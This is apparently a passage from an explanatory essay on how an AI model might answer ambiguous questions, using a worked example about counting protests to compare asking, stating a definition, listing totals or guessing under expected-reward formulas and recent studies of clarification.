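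The model that judged answers on CondAmbigQA did not penalize length. In Berant and colleagues' terms, β, the weight on length, was 0 for the final score, which makes an answer that lists several possibilities hard to outscore. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named actors from five versions of the story. When Gemini could reason before answering, its direct answers outscored every method that asked clarifying questions.

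### The costs for one question about protests

To apply Berant and colleagues' reward to the event log, suppose a user asks how many protests there were in year 2. The chance that the user means definition A is 0.5, with 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. (Leaving out D keeps the arithmetic short.) An answer scores 100 for accuracy if it gives the total under the definition the user meant, and 0 otherwise.

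Every reply needs a few words, so we count only the extra ones. Listing the three definitions with their totals adds 25 words, and stating one definition adds 8. We also assume that a user who sees the wrong definition corrects it, and that a correction carries the same penalty, α, as a question.

| Reply | Expected reward | α = 10, β = 1 | α = 10, β = 0.2 | α = 60, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | 100 − α | **90** | 90 | 40 |
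| Give 113 and state definition A | 100 − 0.5α − 8β | 87 | 93.4 | 46 |
| List all three totals | 100 − 25β | 75 | **95** | 25 |
| Silently guess 113 | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The stated-definition answer comes second in all of these columns, so it is a reasonable choice when the assistant has little idea what α and β are. It comes first if α is 25 and β is 1, scoring 79.5 while asking and listing both score 75.

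The ranking of the three open replies depends on α/β, the number of words the user would read to avoid answering a question. Asking is best below 16, stating between 16 and 34, and listing above 34. The silent guess has an expected regret of 50 points, so it is best only if all the open replies lose more than that.

These results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. Berant and colleagues treat all the listed readings as equally likely, as do Ta and colleagues in their RegretBench test. If A, B and C were equally likely, the silent guess in the last column would score 33 and asking would score highest, at 40. To estimate the probabilities more accurately than by assuming they are equal, the assistant needs to know how many people count strikes as protests.

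The results also depend on how many users correct a wrong definition. If only half the users who see the wrong definition say so, stating drops from 87 to 64.5 in the first column, well below listing. Even half may be too high an estimate, since survey respondents rarely query a word they have misunderstood.

Someone also has to choose α and β. Berant and colleagues take them as given and leave inferring them from users' preferences or feedback for future work.

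### When the user has no definition in mind

Suppose that α is 10 and β is 1, but that 40% of users have never thought about which events count as protests. The reward measures an answer's accuracy under the reading the user intended. These users didn't intend one, so the accuracy of an answer to them is undefined and we have to choose a score for it.

For these users, we could score both asking and stating as guesses. If the assistant asks which definition they mean, they choose one on the spot, which is no better than a guess at what they meant. If it states definition A, they have no reason to correct it. So both replies get 50 for accuracy, minus deductions for their drawbacks. The list keeps full marks because it contains every total.

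| Reply | Users with a definition (60%) | Users without one (40%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| State definition A | 87 | 42 | 69 |
| List | 75 | 75 | **75** |
| Silent guess | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Listing now wins, and on this stipulation it does so whenever more than 30% of users have no definition in mind.

But we could just as reasonably give full marks for any total that is correct under the definition the user chooses or the assistant states. A user who had no definition in mind and reads "113, including strikes and small gatherings" has received a true answer. Under this rule, asking scores 90, stating scores 89 and listing still scores 75. The users and replies are the same as before, so which reply scores best here depends only on the scoring rule.

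All three methods are weaker for contested categories because they assume that the questioner already has a particular goal or meaning in mind. Expected regret requires a probability for each goal the questioner might have. Berant and colleagues' training program assigns the simulated user an interpretation before the conversation starts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tell their simulated user, "You know what you meant". They also tested an inattentive user who sometimes gives replies such as "Just go with your best guess", but the program still scores the answer against that user's hidden interpretation.

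Good results in these tests show that an assistant can recover the interpretation a user already has in mind, but not how it should treat a user who has none. An assistant trained this way may also overvalue clarifying questions, because in training the user who replies already has the correct interpretation. If a real user says "Yes, I suppose so" when asked whether strikes count, the reply may reveal very little about what they originally meant.

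*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies users who don't yet know what they want. Its simulated user begins with a vague wish, such as a poem about an animal. The user can ask for something more specific, such as a cat, only after the assistant has helped them discover that wish by mentioning it or showing an example. The question "What type of pet?" doesn't help this user, but a draft about a dog may help them realise that they want a pet.

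When Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. On drawing tasks, its score for uncovering their wishes fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B offered concrete options, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. In a study with 75 people, models that Kim and colleagues had trained for this purpose made users more satisfied and helped them finish writing tasks sooner.

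This is some evidence for showing an undecided user the possible definitions and their totals. But each simulated user has hidden wishes from the start, and the assistant only helps to uncover them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their intentions entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. If the assistant always lists definition A first, many undecided users may adopt A for that reason.

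*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people form preferences as well as elicit the ones they already have. It criticises GPT-5.2 for ending a conversation early after a user said they were "open" or "flexible" about most of the remaining details. That criticism makes sense when someone is choosing a dress and may not know they dislike long sleeves until they see some. It applies less well when someone wants a count of protests and doesn't mind whether it includes strikes. More questions would make that user choose a definition without making the count more accurate.

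### What the formula leaves out

A correct answer earns 100 points whether the user is settling a bet or making an insurance claim. Following Dong, Hu and colleagues, we can make a correct answer worth more when more depends on it. If it is worth 300 points and α and β are still 60 and 3, stating the definition scores 246, asking 240, listing 225 and guessing silently 150. Guessing silently drops from first place to last, although the user finds questions and long answers just as tiresome as before. Ta and colleagues also note that extra confirmation may be better than a shorter conversation when the stakes are high.

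It is hard to decide how many points to deduct for a serious mistake. *Act or Clarify?* points out that an overly long answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is "no obvious common currency" for comparing the two.

An answer that states its definition is useful in large part because the user can correct it. If the assistant has already published 113 in the city's official register, the correction may come too late. An assistant should therefore be more willing to ask first when an action is hard to reverse, such as publishing a figure or submitting a claim, than when it is replying in a chat.

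The formula also gives an odd result when no correction is possible. With β at 1, stating definition A then scores 42, less than silently guessing A. Both replies get zero accuracy if the user meant B, and stating the definition loses 8 more points. But only the stated definition lets the user see the mistake, and the formula doesn't count that benefit.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response. Everyone saw three responses, two of which broke an explicit requirement of the task.

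People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Because the responses they received followed the preferences they had just given, the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

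A user who has told the assistant to leave out strikes may likewise be less inclined to check that it did. α doesn't include this risk. After the user chooses a definition, the assistant can reduce the risk by repeating the definition and listing the parts of the count.

The formula scores an answer only by what the user wanted and ignores its effects on other people. Suppose the mayor means definition E, which counts only marches that closed the city centre for a whole day. An assistant that replies "There were 4 protests" gets the top score, even if the mayor puts the number in a press release and residents conclude that the city was almost free of protest. Similarly, whether an assassination counts as terrorism may matter to both the theatre owner and the insurer, but only one of them may be talking to the assistant.

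We could subtract points for misleading other people, but somebody would have to decide how much their interests count. A simpler safeguard is for the assistant to first exclude definitions that have no good support, and only then weigh the downsides of each reply to decide whether to ask, state or list. If the mayor insists on E, the assistant can still give the figure with its definition: "Four marches closed the city centre for a whole day."
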